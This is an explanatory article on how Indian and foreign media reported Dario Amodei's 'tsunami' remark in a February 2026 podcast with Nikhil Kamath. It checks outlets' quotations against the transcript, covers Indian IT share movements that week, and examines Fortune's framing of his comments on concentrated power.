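# How the world's media received Dario Amodei's "tsunami" interview with Nikhil Kamath

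## What did Amodei say to Nikhil Kamath, and in what setting?

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave an interview in Bengaluru to Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor who hosts the podcast *People by WTF*. Amodei compared the approach of human-level AI (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) to a tsunami that people can see coming but explain away as a trick of the light. The comparison takes up about forty words of a 68-minute conversation. Kamath mentioned the tsunami in the episode's title, and news outlets in India and abroad used it in their headlines.

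### Amodei, Kamath and the podcast's listeners

In the interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei said he had studied physics, taken a doctorate in biophysics and expected to become a professor. But biology began to seem too complicated for humans to understand, and early neural networks made him think AI might be able to understand it. He worked at Baidu and Google, then moved to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he was there from 2016 to 2020, and his last post was vice president of research. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing him at a talk, credited him with helping to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of OpenAI's ChatGPT. He and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them mostly to other businesses. He told Kamath he had not been convinced that OpenAI was serious about building the technology "in the right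 way".

Kamath made his name in finance with Zerodha, which he and his brother Nithin founded in August 2010 and which ThePrint credits with introducing low-cost discount share trading in India. Open's *Why PM Modi picked Nikhil Kamath for his podcast debut* counts him among the country's richest self-made entrepreneurs and describes his two-hour conversation with Narendra Modi, the prime minister's first podcast interview. Elon Musk appeared on Kamath's podcast in late 2025. The Indian news agency IANS used the podcast's other name, "WTF is", in *Elon Musk features in new teaser of Nikhil Kamath’s upcoming podcast episode*.

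Kamath told Amodei that he speaks to "the aspiring entrepreneur in India", and later narrowed this to people of 20 or 25 who are wondering which college to attend and what to learn. He asked several questions on their behalf. He isn't a programmer, and said he had recently hired a developer to teach him for a couple of hours a day, largely out of a fear of missing out.

Amodei pitched his answers to match, using everyday comparisons. Scaling laws are the finding that AI models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data with more computing power. He compared them to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs short. He compared AI policy to steering a car around trees and potholes. The tsunami was another of these comparisons, and nothing in the transcript suggests that he meant it as the headline.

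### From the recording to the release

Amodei had first visited India in October 2025. He met Modi in New Delhi, where, according to PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, they discussed Anthropic's expansion and a fivefold rise since June in Indian use of Claude Code, its programming tool. On 10 October, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, hosted a dinner in Bengaluru for 35 to 40 technology and startup figures, with Amodei as guest of honour, according to Storyboard18's *Inside Nandan Nilekani’s Koramangala dinner for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Infosys is one of India's largest IT services companies, which write, run and maintain software for clients abroad.

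Amodei returned to India in mid-February 2026. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru on 16 February, and Reuters' *Anthropic's revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei* (2026) reported that India was Claude's largest market after the United States. Anthropic also held a summit for software builders there the same day and listed Amodei first among the speakers. By 19 February he was in New Delhi, addressing heads of state and executives at the India AI Impact Summit. According to Business Today (2026), he told them he had spent the last few days meeting Indian builders and businesses.

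The transcript gives no recording date, but details in the conversation help narrow it down. Kamath says they are in the northern part of Bangalore (Bengaluru), and Amodei says this is his second time in India. Kamath has already read an essay that Amodei published on 26 January. He also guesses that Anthropic is worth "400 billion or 380 billion" dollars, and the investor GIC (2026) announced a funding round at $380 billion on 12 February. This last clue is weaker because valuations often leak before they are announced.

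One of Amodei's remarks suggests an earlier recording date. He says that use and revenue in India have doubled since his October visit, "three, three and a half months" before, which would put the recording in late January if counted from the Nilekani dinner. He was probably speaking loosely, since Reuters reported that he told his Bengaluru audience on 16 February that revenue had doubled over four months. The interview was most likely recorded on 16 February or within a day or two of it.

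Kamath likes to release clips ahead of an episode. He released at least two before the Musk interview and did the same with Amodei. Indian outlets were reporting the Amodei teaser by 22 February, two days before the full interview came out. One such report, TelecomLive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath’s podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning*, puts the tsunami remark next to Amodei's view that a small group of leaders should not control the technology's future. In the full interview, he expressed his discomfort with concentrated power earlier, in answer to a different question.

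The report also quotes the tsunami remark without the clause "It's so close we can see it on the horizon". It isn't clear whether the clause was missing from the clip or the reporter cut it. The clause makes clear that people can see the wave and are dismissing it as a trick of the light. Without it, they could simply be unaware of the wave.

The full episode came out on 24 February. Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a summary that takes its heading from the episode's title, gives the running time as 4,115 seconds. Amodei's wording in the interview differs from that title. He speaks of "this tsunami", never an "AI tsunami", and describes it as still on the horizon rather than already here.

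### The tsunami passage

Besides the tsunami, the conversation covered Amodei's career, scaling laws, Anthropic's governance, Kamath's doubts about Amodei's motives, machine consciousness, the outlook for coding and IT services, careers for young people, open-source models, data centres and biotechnology. Amodei used the tsunami image roughly twenty minutes in. Flecto's timings place it between 17:41, when one of his essays appears on screen, and 22:44, when the talk turns to Kamath's use of Claude.

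Kamath asked about two of those essays. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from 2024, describes the good that powerful AI could do. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei posted on his own site on 26 January 2026, warns over some 20,000 words of bioterrorism, autocracy, upheaval at work and further concentration of wealth. The second essay had already drawn wide coverage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world on the day it appeared, Quartz described it as a "civilizational-risk map", and Fortune (2026) reported a "tremendous amount of buzz" on social media.

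Kamath took the two essays as evidence of a "180-degree shift" from optimism to scepticism, and asked what had changed Amodei's mind. Amodei disagreed, saying he had held both visions all along. Each essay took him about a year, he said, and he finished them only when he was on holiday or otherwise away from running the company, so he wrote "the light and then the dark" as he found the time. Fortune lent this some support when it examined what was new in the January essay, noting that he had been warning of catastrophic risks for years.

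Kamath tried again, asking whether Amodei's perspective had changed. Amodei began his reply by saying that he was neither more positive nor more negative than before, because the things that had gone better than expected and the things that had gone worse roughly cancelled out. The tsunami image comes in the second half of this comparison. The Singju Post splits the reply with a heading of its own, "The Tsunami on the Horizon", which makes the image look like the start of a new topic.

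Amodei began with the good news, saying that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, had amazed him. Researchers had found neurons that correspond to very specific concepts, and circuits that keep track of rhymes in poetry. He was also encouraged by work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their makers intend, and on "constitutions", the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude.

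Then he turned to what had gone worse. He said he was "a bit disappointed" by public awareness and by the actions of wider society. It surprised him that the models were, "in my view", so close to "reaching the level of human intelligence" while there was no "wider recognition in society of what's about to happen". He gives no argument in this passage that human-level AI is near, and a listener who doubts that it is will not find the lack of recognition surprising.

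Amodei then says "it's as if this tsunami is coming at us," close enough to see on the horizon, and yet people come up with reasons to believe that no wave is there and that what they see is "just a trick of the light".

Amodei's tsunami metaphor is at least as much about denial as about scale. The word suggests size and destruction to almost any reader, but he doesn't describe the wave's height, the damage it will do or the people it will hit. He describes how near it is and how people on the shore see something odd in the water and explain it away. A summary that mentions only the wave leaves out his complaint about this denial.

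The tsunami metaphor fits less well with other things Amodei said, because nobody can steer a tsunami. Later in the interview, he compares AI to a car whose driver can avoid the potholes and may occasionally need to slow down, and his case for regulation depends on people having that kind of control. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that he had also used the January essay to criticise "doomerism" about AI and its exaggerated language. A natural disaster was an odd metaphor for him to choose a few weeks later, though it suited the point about denial well enough.

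After the tsunami image, Amodei turns from how close the technology is to its dangers. He says the public has not been aware of the risks, "and therefore governments haven't acted to address them", which implies that officials act when the public is worried. He adds that there is "even an ideology" of accelerating as fast as possible, but doesn't say who holds it. He grants that the technology has benefits and reminds Kamath that he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, then repeats that nobody has properly grasped the risks and that "there certainly hasn't been action".

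That last claim is too strong, because a few minutes earlier he had praised SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose the safety and security tests they have run. It exempts firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so by his count it applies to Anthropic and three or four others. The law is still government action, and Anthropic had argued for it, though a transparency law in one state may well fall far short of what he wants from governments.

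He says technical efforts to keep AI under control have gone "a little better than I expected", while public awareness has fallen slightly short of his hopes, leaving him "about where I was a few years ago". The interview's best-known warning therefore comes from an answer in which he concludes that his outlook is roughly unchanged. That doesn't make the warning insincere, since he could have been just as alarmed for years, but anyone who reported it as a sign of growing alarm misread the answer.

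In this passage, Amodei also gives no date beyond "so close" and "about to happen," and he does not mention jobs. He had been more definite about timing in the January essay, where he wrote, in a passage that Axios quoted, that if progress kept up its exponential pace, which he called uncertain, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. When work comes up later in the interview, he discusses which kinds of task AI will take over first but does not say how many people will lose their jobs.

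At the end of the interview, Amodei returned to the subject of denial, without the tsunami metaphor. Kamath asked what Amodei knew that Kamath and his listeners did not. Amodei said not much, because most of his worldview follows from what anyone can observe. Over ten years, he had noticed a temptation to think "that can't happen", because it would be too weird or too big a change, or because somebody must already be dealing with it. He said that extending a simple curve had repeatedly led to conclusions that "almost no one believes".

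## How did the Indian press report the interview?

Indian reporters first wrote about the teaser, on 22 February. When the full episode came out two days later, they turned to Amodei's tsunami remark, and by the next morning several outlets had moved on to jobs and careers. Over those few days, reporters dropped many of his qualifications, and some outlets quoted sentences he never spoke.

### From the teaser to the wire story

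TelecomLive's report on the teaser mentioned the tsunami, concentrated power and the "enormous economic and geopolitical stakes" of AI. In the full interview, Amodei talks about the stakes when explaining why he left OpenAI. He and his co-founders believed that if the models were going to match the human brain, the economic, geopolitical and safety implications would be enormous, and so "we better get this right". Either the clip or the reporter had combined remarks from separate answers about his career, his power and his disappointment with the public.

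Once the episode was out, reporters could hear each remark in context, but they still combined the tsunami remark with Amodei's point about economic and geopolitical implications. The news agency IANS wrote that society was not fully prepared for economic and geopolitical change. The financial news site Moneycontrol, in a story reposted on a blog as mantermbs' *'AI tsunami is coming'* (2026), wrote that Amodei "added" the point about implications, although he had made it well before he mentioned a tsunami. Together, the remarks read as a forecast of upheaval, while the tsunami passage alone is a complaint that people don't recognise how close human-level AI is.

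The news agency IANS's version seems to have spread most widely. *‘AI tsunami’ is coming, world dangerously underprepared* (2026) went out from New Delhi on 24 February, and four outlets ran all or part of this one reporter's account. The Lokmat Times timestamped its copy 18:15 and added a disclaimer that the text came straight from the agency's feed and no editor had reviewed it. The Morung Express, in the north-eastern state of Nagaland, printed the text word for word. The Free Press Journal ran the story the next morning under a short summary of its own, and LatestLY carried the opening paragraph.

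### "World dangerously underprepared"

IANS attributed its whole headline to Amodei by putting his name after a colon, as Indian newspapers often do. The words "tsunami" and "coming" are his, but the "AI" in front of "tsunami" comes from the episode's title. The headline also omits "it's as if", which he used to introduce the image, and refers to the world where he spoke of "society".

The wire story's headline used the phrase "dangerously underprepared", which appears neither in The Singju Post's transcript nor in the body of the story. The reporter wrote that society "is not fully prepared", and somebody at the agency evidently strengthened the wording for the headline.

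The headline is still a defensible inference. Amodei did say that people had not properly grasped the risks and that governments had not acted, and a society in that position can reasonably be called underprepared. But the headline overstates his concern. He was only "a bit disappointed", and his outlook had barely changed. IANS left this out, along with the progress on controlling AI that he had contrasted with the tsunami.

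The agency did credit Amodei with a "balanced perspective", citing his line "My instinct is we're about to cure a lot of diseases". But he said this when Kamath asked him to name an industry to invest in, after he had declined to name a stock he would buy with a hundred dollars. The wire story reports his good news about medicine but not his good news about safety.

Moneycontrol quoted more of the tsunami passage than IANS did and included the sentence before it, but an ellipsis replaced the words "in my view": "we are ... so close to these models reaching the level of human intelligence". Only those words in the sentence showed that Amodei was presenting the closeness of human-level AI as his own opinion, which many researchers might dispute, rather than as a fact that the public has failed to notice.

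IANS reproduced the tsunami passage almost exactly, but other quotations in its wire story are less reliable. The agency put quotation marks around a paraphrase when it quoted Amodei as saying that AI systems were "increasingly" handling coding, maths and scientific research. In the transcript, he says that code and software engineering are becoming "more and more AI-focused", and then, "Things like math and science as well."

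IANS also merged two speakers' words into one quotation, which it attributed to Amodei. Amodei had said that a model training on maths problems or coding environments isn't getting data "in the traditional sense", since it learns by trying to solve the problems. Kamath replied, "It's more synthetic. You're creating the data." IANS ran the two remarks together and dropped "in the traditional sense". This did little harm, because Amodei went on to accept "synthetic data" as one way of describing it.

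More seriously, IANS and Moneycontrol changed what Amodei said about timing. He said that software engineering would take longer to automate than coding, but that AI doing it "end to end is going to happen as well". He gave no date. IANS wrote that he believed this "could happen sooner than many expect", and Moneycontrol quoted him as saying it "will happen soon". Moneycontrol's career story, published at about the same time, quoted the sentence correctly, ending "gonna happen as well".

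The broadcaster NDTV had a blunter headline than IANS but a better brief summary, which gave both sides of Amodei's comparison. The headline, *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One's Ready'*, introduces a video clip and leaves out his optimism, and its second half is not in the transcript. Beneath it, NDTV mentioned Amodei's optimism about interpretability and alignment, and wrote that technical progress in controlling AI might be ahead of his expectations while society lagged behind.

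### Quotations that are not in the transcript

Moneycontrol's career story, which the same blog reposted as mantermbs' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s career advice for young Indians* (2026), quotes Amodei as comparing the present to "standing on the shore while a massive wave gathers in the distance". Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans* (2026) has him "standing on a shoreline while a massive wave builds in the distance". Amodei said neither phrase, and reporters quoting the same recording would not have used different verbs, so the image probably began as somebody's description. It appears without quotation marks in telecomlive's *‘Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer,’ warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, which describes a person on a shoreline while a tsunami gathers force.

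The new wording leaves out the denial in Amodei's metaphor. He described people who look at the wave and explain it away, but in the new version somebody on the shoreline only watches it grow.

Moneycontrol's reporter paraphrased Amodei as saying that jobs rooted in "interpersonal understanding and real-world context" might prove more resilient than purely technical ones. NDTV used nearly the same paraphrase in a feature on careers, and Firstpost presented it as a direct quotation. The three outlets probably drew on one another or a common source, as well as on the podcast.

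Firstpost also reversed one of his points. Amodei said that a person who does 5% of a task while AI does the rest becomes much more productive, but that when AI reaches 99% "it becomes harder". Firstpost quoted him as saying that at 99% the human role narrows "but becomes even more important". The article ends with another quotation that isn't in the transcript, in which he advises people not to try to "outcompete AI" but to double down on uniquely human skills.

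Firstpost got the timing wrong in its opening, writing that AI "could soon surpass humans in almost every domain". Amodei had said that in "the long run" it was "possible, maybe even likely" that AI would be better than most humans at basically everything. Firstpost did report his caution elsewhere, including his advice to take things "one step at a time".

Some outlets brought in claims from other occasions. Northeast Herald's *As AI takes over tech, Anthropic CEO urges youth* (2026) added Amodei's forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos that models "might be six to twelve months away" from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do. The Herald named Davos as the source, but introduced the forecast as a warning that such jobs could become "largely obsolete" within a year. Amodei had prefaced the forecast with "I don't know", and he was talking about what models could do,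 not how quickly employers would cut jobs.

Amodei's older phrase for powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", does occur in the interview. He recalls having used it before and says that capable robots would go beyond it, so an outlet that quoted the phrase may have taken it from the interview rather than from earlier material. His warnings about the loss of entry-level office jobs, however, do not appear in the interview.

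### Kamath's questions about work

Indian reporters also framed the interview around work, which suited both Kamath's audience and the country's economy. India has a roughly $300 billion IT services industry, and Kamath grew up in Bengaluru while it was transforming the city. He asked Amodei what part India would play now.

Amodei answered with a fairly specific sales pitch. He said he had met all the major Indian IT companies on his October visit, and that Anthropic was beginning to work with most or all of them. Other foreign companies came to India for consumers, he said, but Anthropic wanted to supply businesses that already knew the market, so that AI could "enhance what they're doing".

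Kamath replied by comparing the situation to a steam engine, which needs a man to operate it at first, though the operator matters less as machines improve. He asked whether the IT companies that became Anthropic's partners today would be in that man's position in ten years.

Amodei conceded that AI agents would automate more over time and called this "a problem for everyone". He defended the companies by pointing to "moats", advantages that a competitor cannot easily copy. He argued that as writing software gets easier, some moats disappear and others become more important. He said that AI had done little in the physical world so far, and that many Indian IT firms are also consultants, with a "big web of relationships" and knowledge of how institutions work.

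He supported this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. When part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit the overall speed-up. Suppose coding takes 60 of the 100 hours in a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 46 hours, 40 of them spent on other work, so it is only about 2.2 times faster overall. Amodei's point was that companies might find their real strength in the work that AI doesn't speed up.

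The argument may not comfort an IT company that charges by the hour. By the same sum, it has 46 hours to bill instead of 100. The remaining work may be more valuable, but the company would have to raise its prices or win many more projects to earn as much as before. Amodei said that companies would "need to adapt very fast" but did not discuss how they charge.

Kamath said, "I don't know if I buy that fully." He was already using AI to handle some of his relationships and conversations, and thought agents might eventually maintain most of them. If so, the moat Amodei had just described would be lost to AI, just as coding would be.

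Amodei answered that the chain of companies always ends with people, and gave radiology as his example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would replace radiologists. Amodei said that AI did become better at reading scans, but that there are no fewer radiologists, because they walk patients through the results. He gave no figures. He added that the pattern "may not be true everywhere", that AI might advance quickly into new areas, and that in the long run it might surpass most people even at "the human touch". By the end he had granted much of Kamath's objection, and they disagreed mainly about how long the moats would last.

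Kamath then asked on behalf of his listeners which industries AI would disrupt and which had more time. Amodei recommended "tasks that involve relating to people". Kamath asked whether only coding was going away or also engineering, by which he meant designing a whole system. Amodei replied that coding was "going away first", then rephrased this to say that AI models were doing it first. He said the wider job of engineering would take longer, and that even after AI could do all of it, people might still design products, judge what users want and manage teams of AI models.

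Amodei based this argument on what he called comparative advantage. Someone who does 5% of a task while AI does the other 95% becomes "20 times more productive", since the same hours now cover twenty tasks. Economists use the term slightly differently, to mean that people gain by specialising in whatever they give up least to do, even if a rival is better at everything. A twentyfold gain also doesn't guarantee anyone a job. If customers want only five times as much software, a quarter of the programmers could write it. Amodei thought there was "surprisingly much" opportunity in sharing work with AI this way, but he didn't say how much more software the world would buy.

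Finally, Kamath asked what to study if he were 25 and wanted "a capitalistic win in the next decade", leaving aside anything with a physical interface. Amodei named no degree or college, but suggested building on AI, working in its supply chain, or entering a human-centred profession. His supply-chain example, semiconductors, didn't quite meet Kamath's condition, because he recommended it partly for its physical element. Above all, he recommended critical thinking, because AI can fake images and video and people will need "street smarts" to avoid scams and false beliefs.

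### How the career stories shortened his answers

Inshorts is an app that publishes very short news summaries. Its *Anthropic CEO shares career advice for Indian students* quotes Amodei in the headline as saying that "coding is going away", leaving out the word "first". He was describing the order in which AI takes over tasks, but the shortened quote reads as if he were telling students that an occupation will vanish. The summary does go on to list the design and management work that he thought might remain.

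Other outlets kept the order of Amodei's predictions. The Mainstream's *Anthropic CEO highlights future career paths for students* (2026) said that AI would take over coding before the broader engineering role. NDTV, in a story on whether AI will replace software engineers, quoted the radiologist example and Amodei's warning that it might not hold everywhere. But it garbled the sentence about what would be left for people by attaching his list of those tasks to a statement that AI models would do software engineering.

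Another NDTV story made a more consequential mistake. *What's Anthropic's Plan In India?* says Amodei compared AI to the steam engine, quotes the sentence about needing a human to operate it as his, and repeats the comparison under the headline. Kamath said that sentence, and he was challenging Amodei. The story presents his objection as part of Amodei's account of history and omits Kamath's reply that he didn't fully buy Amodei's answer. As a result, it describes a partnership plan without showing that Kamath doubted it.

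When Moneycontrol, Firstpost and NDTV told young Indians to build on AI, they also left out the risk that the AI's supplier might become a competitor. Earlier in the interview, Kamath had asked what would stop Anthropic from copying a successful application that someone in Bengaluru had built on Claude. Amodei would not promise that Anthropic would never launch competing products. He warned against making a "wrapper", a thin layer over someone else's model, and advised founders to pick fields that need specialist knowledge, such as biology or financial regulation.

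By the end of the week some outlets had moved on to medicine. New India Abroad's *Nikhil Kamath, Anthropic CEO on AI’s biotech impact* led with Amodei's prediction of a biotech "renaissance", and FinTech BizNews' *Anthropic CEO’s Insights On AI’s Next Frontier, Biotech Acceleration & Data* (2026) covered the same subject on 27 February. Both presented the conversation as a briefing on an industry's prospects.

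### Indian IT shares that week

Indian IT shares fell sharply on the day the episode came out. The Nifty IT index tracks ten of the largest companies in the sector. The closing levels below come from India Infoline (2026) up to 20 February, and from *Nifty IT index crash today* (Thapliyal, 2026) after that.

| Date | Nifty IT close | Change on the day | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 33,075 | +1.0% | Infosys and Anthropic announce a partnership |
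| 18 February | 32,668 | −1.2% | |
| 19 February | 32,319 | −1.1% | |
| 20 February | 32,004 | −1.0% | |
| 23 February | 31,551 | −1.4% | First trading day after the teaser |
| 24 February | 30,053 | −4.7% | Full episode and IANS story |

The index lost about 6% in the two sessions after the teaser, but it had already been falling for three sessions. *Infosys, HCL Tech, TCS, Tech Mahindra* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported that IT shares dropped on 23 February while the wider market rose. The next day's fall took IT shares to a 30-month low, according to *IT rout drags Indian markets* (The Financial Express, 2026).

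Business reporters explained the fall without reference to the podcast. Thapliyal attributed it to a Wall Street sell-off that followed an Anthropic blog post about using Claude Code to modernise programs in COBOL, a decades-old language still common in large-scale data processing. He also cited a Citrini Research note describing a scenario in which clients cancel contracts with Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro at an accelerating rate through 2027. Outlook Money's *With Today's Crash, Nifty IT Index Enters Bear Territory* explained that rewriting old software like this is steady, high-margin work for Indian outsourcing companies, and that investors feared AI would leave the companies with smaller teams and fewer hours to bill.

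Neither article mentions the interview. The timing also counts against it as a cause, since the Lokmat Times's copy of the wire story is timestamped after the market closed. Traders could have seen the teaser earlier, but it contained nothing about Indian IT companies that would explain a fall of nearly 5% in a day. On 25 February, when newspapers across the country were reporting the tsunami remark, IT shares rose by as much as 3% (Business Standard, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *IT Stocks Rally As Anthropic-Salesforce Deal Allays Fears Of AI Disruption* (2026) attributed the rise to a deal between Anthropic and the American software company Salesforce.

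Moneycontrol discussed the markets as background to the interview. It wrote that Amodei's remarks came amid anxiety about AI, and described an earlier sell-off in February known as the "Claude Crash". Indian readers were therefore getting a warning about AI from the head of a company whose products were already unsettling one of the country's biggest industries.

The ten companies lost $68.6 billion in market value in February up to the 24th, according to Reuters' *Indian shares trail regional peers on $68.6 billion IT rout* (2026), with Tata Consultancy Services down about $21.9 billion and Infosys about $16.3 billion. Sethuraman (2026) reported in *FPIs sold IT stocks heavily despite positive net inflows in February* that it was the sector's worst month since 2008 and that foreign investors sold nearly 17,000 crore rupees (170 billion) of IT shares.

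Investors had been weighing the question Kamath put to Amodei. The Infosys partnership lifted the index on 17 February (Talukdar, 2026, *IT stocks*), and Amodei made the same case for IT companies then as he did on the podcast. He said that an AI model that works in a demonstration is a long way from one that works in a regulated industry, and that closing the gap takes "domain expertise" (The Goan, 2026). A week later, the COBOL post gave investors reason to think that the companies would have less work. Application services make up between 40% and 70% of their revenue, according to Reuters.

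### Indian commentators

IANS, Moneycontrol, Firstpost and NDTV quoted no Indian economist, engineer or IT executive in reply to Amodei. For comparison, Firstpost cited Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both expect AI to overtake people soon. None of the four outlets asked anyone whether human-level AI was close, so the claim on which the tsunami passage depends went unchallenged in their coverage.

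The Indian analysts who did speak that week discussed shares. At the brokerage Motilal Oswal, a team led by Abhishek Pathak told clients there were "no easy answers" to whether AI would eventually make IT services obsolete, and thought the story of AI threatening large parts of the economy might be "too strong to shake" in the short term. Sachin Jasuja of Centricity WealthTech advised investors to wait for guidance from the companies' management. V. K. Vijayakumar of Geojit Investments said on 25 February that the sustained selling might be over.

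Kamath remained the interview's most prominent Indian sceptic, and he also had doubts about AI companies' finances. In a post on 25 February, which the Northeast Herald reproduced, he placed Amodei at "the absolute top of this new world", adding "for however long". The conversation had left him wondering what AI companies would do to jobs, when they "aren't really profitable yet" and have "cukoo valuations".

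## How was it reported outside India?

The American business magazine Fortune covered the interview on 24 February, the day the full episode came out. Its story appeared at 12:32 p.m. in New York, nearly five hours after the Lokmat Times posted the IANS wire story. IANS led with the tsunami remark, while Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental* (Angelo, 2026) led with Amodei's unease about how few people control AI and reached the tsunami remark more than halfway down.

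The theme had already come up in India, in TelecomLive's report on the teaser, but Angelo made it his main subject.

### What Amodei said about power

Kamath told Amodei that if AI was now determining which industries got what, "you today are probably the most relevant person in the world". He asked whether someone who had been on the way to becoming a teacher was best equipped for that position.

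Amodei began by disputing the premise, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said that chipmakers, their equipment suppliers, rival model makers, application builders, governments and civil society also matter. He hoped there wasn't "just one tiny set of people that's relevant", and said Anthropic was trying to broaden the set.

Amodei then granted that the question was fair. He said there was "a certain randomness" to how a few people end up leading companies that grow so fast and may soon power so much of the economy. He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power", which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that he had said so publicly before.

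Amodei said much of his work was an attempt to preserve "a balance of power against the natural grain of this technology". He described Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as "some check on what one single person is doing". The trust's members have no financial interest in the company, and it ultimately appoints most of the board. He also wanted "proactive" but "sensible" regulation that didn't slow the technology down, because he thought governments and the people who elect them should have a say.

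These measures are modest compared with the problem. The Trust may restrain Amodei, since a board can dismiss a chief executive, but it has no power over rival companies, and Anthropic would be just as powerful under another chief executive. SB 53, the California disclosure law he cited as a model, doesn't limit the companies' size or influence. Limiting them would take further government action, which disclosure might help guide.

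Kamath also raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which regulation protects the companies it is meant to restrain by making life harder for newcomers. Amodei said he didn't agree "at all", and pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. That is a good answer for this one law, because startups bear none of the cost, but it doesn't address the advantages the leading companies already have. Amodei had mentioned one of these, computing power, a few minutes earlier, when he said he left academia because AI research needed a lot of it and most of that work was happening in industry.

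The phrase "almost by accident" also fits poorly with Amodei's account of how Anthropic began. He and his co-founders already expected AI to have enormous consequences when they left OpenAI. He claimed only that luck decided who ended up in charge, which may well be true, but the founders had foreseen that whoever built these models would matter a great deal.

### Fortune's Gilded Age comparison

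Angelo opened with the Gilded Age, the period of vast American industrial fortunes in the late nineteenth century. His example was 18 November 1883, "the Day of Two Noons", when railway companies in the United States and Canada replaced many local times with four time zones and many clocks struck noon twice. He wrote that a new kind of concentration was emerging in AI and that some of its architects were "deeply uneasy" about it.

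Amodei had told Kamath that the technology itself tends to concentrate power and that he was pushing against this. Angelo's opening instead presents him as a successor to industrial giants who amassed power, such as Cornelius Vanderbilt. That is arguably a fairer picture than Amodei's own, since investors had just valued the company he runs at $380 billion.

It also presents a remark about control as if it were about money. In his answer to Kamath, Amodei talks about who should have a say and doesn't mention anyone's wealth. Angelo went on to report two figures that don't measure who controls AI: the estimated $550 billion that tech billionaires in the United States added to their net worth in 2025, which he took from the Financial Times, and the $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk.

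Angelo had some basis for this in Amodei's January essay, which he quoted on "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence they would buy. He also reported that Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei had used the Gilded Age comparison in the same essay when discussing the size of today's fortunes. The article was therefore reasonably faithful to Amodei's wider views, but it presented his answer to Kamath as being about a different subject.

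These worries were not new. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi had judged Amodei's January essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

Private railway companies had set the time for a whole continent, and Angelo could have used that example to introduce Amodei's argument that voters should have a say in private decisions on that scale. But Angelo left out both the Trust and the call for regulation, so Amodei came across as troubled by his own power and seemed to have nothing to propose. A month earlier, by contrast, the magazine's AI editor had recommended Amodei's essay "more for his remedies than his warnings" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

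The magazine also strengthened the wording. It changed "at least somewhat uncomfortable" to "deep discomfort" in the headline and dropped both uses of "almost" from "almost overnight, almost by accident". The headline change is milder than "dangerously underprepared" in the IANS headline, because "at least somewhat" leaves room for a stronger feeling and Angelo quoted the sentence accurately further down. His paraphrase is less careful. He wrote that "pure chance" was part of the reason some AI companies had accumulated so much power, but Amodei had been talking about which people end up leading such companies.

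### The tsunami in Fortune

Angelo quoted Amodei's tsunami comparison, including both the wave on the horizon and the "trick of the light", so his report kept the complaint about denial. He made it slightly less clear by writing that many people "remain ignorant" of what AI can do, which is different from denying it.

He left out the sentence before the tsunami image, where Amodei says the models are close to human intelligence, and wrote instead that Amodei believes AI advancement is "about to skyrocket". That is a different claim, because a technology can come close to human level without improving any faster than before, and Amodei had said nothing in the passage about a sudden acceleration.

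The article also omits the sentences after the tsunami image, including the one about governments failing to act because the public isn't aware of the risks. That sentence linked the article's two subjects. Amodei wanted governments to act as a counterweight to companies like his, and he was disappointed that the public wasn't pressing them to. Without that sentence, the tsunami reads as a separate worry under its own subheading.

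Unlike most of the Indian stories, Angelo's presented Anthropic as one of the companies causing the wave it was warning about. He described the company as "part of the seismic shift" behind it. Earlier that month Anthropic had released industry plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its tool for office work, and he connected that release with a trillion-dollar fall in software shares. On the day of the article, Anthropic launched more products, for human resources and investment banking. Because nobody causes a real tsunami, Amodei's metaphor could easily leave a listener thinking of AI as something that simply happens to people.

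Angelo called such warnings "surprising" from somebody who benefits from AI, and closed with Amodei's reply to this sort of suspicion: "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." He didn't mention that Kamath had raised the suspicion with Amodei directly. In the interview, the line comes well before the tsunami remark, after Kamath asks whether Amodei's "projection of humility" is just something the head of a profit-seeking company has to do. Amodei answered that regulation holds Anthropic back commercially, that the company had disagreed publicly with the American administration, and that people should judge AI companies by what they do.

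Kamath pressed the point again later, saying that people now distrust anybody who claims to be doing good. He had been in the room at Davos when Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talked about AI leaders coming together to keep change from going too fast. He thought such talk "creates more distrust than trust" on social media.

Angelo introduced Kamath as the podcast's host and an "Indian investor" but wrote nothing else about India. The article doesn't mention Indian IT companies, careers for young people, Anthropic's business in Bengaluru, or jobs in general, the main subject of much of the Indian coverage. Fortune did cover jobs elsewhere. Its *Dario Amodei* topic page lists two other stories from the same day, and in one of them the creator of Claude Code predicts that software engineers could "go extinct this year". The other is an Associated Press report that Pete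 Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was to meet Amodei over a clash between safe-AI principles and military contracting, so the question of who controls AI was already news in the United States that day.

### Spanish, German, Greek and Chinese

The Spanish-language technology site WWWhat's New published an analysis of what lay behind the warning. Like Fortune, it described Kamath as an Indian investor.

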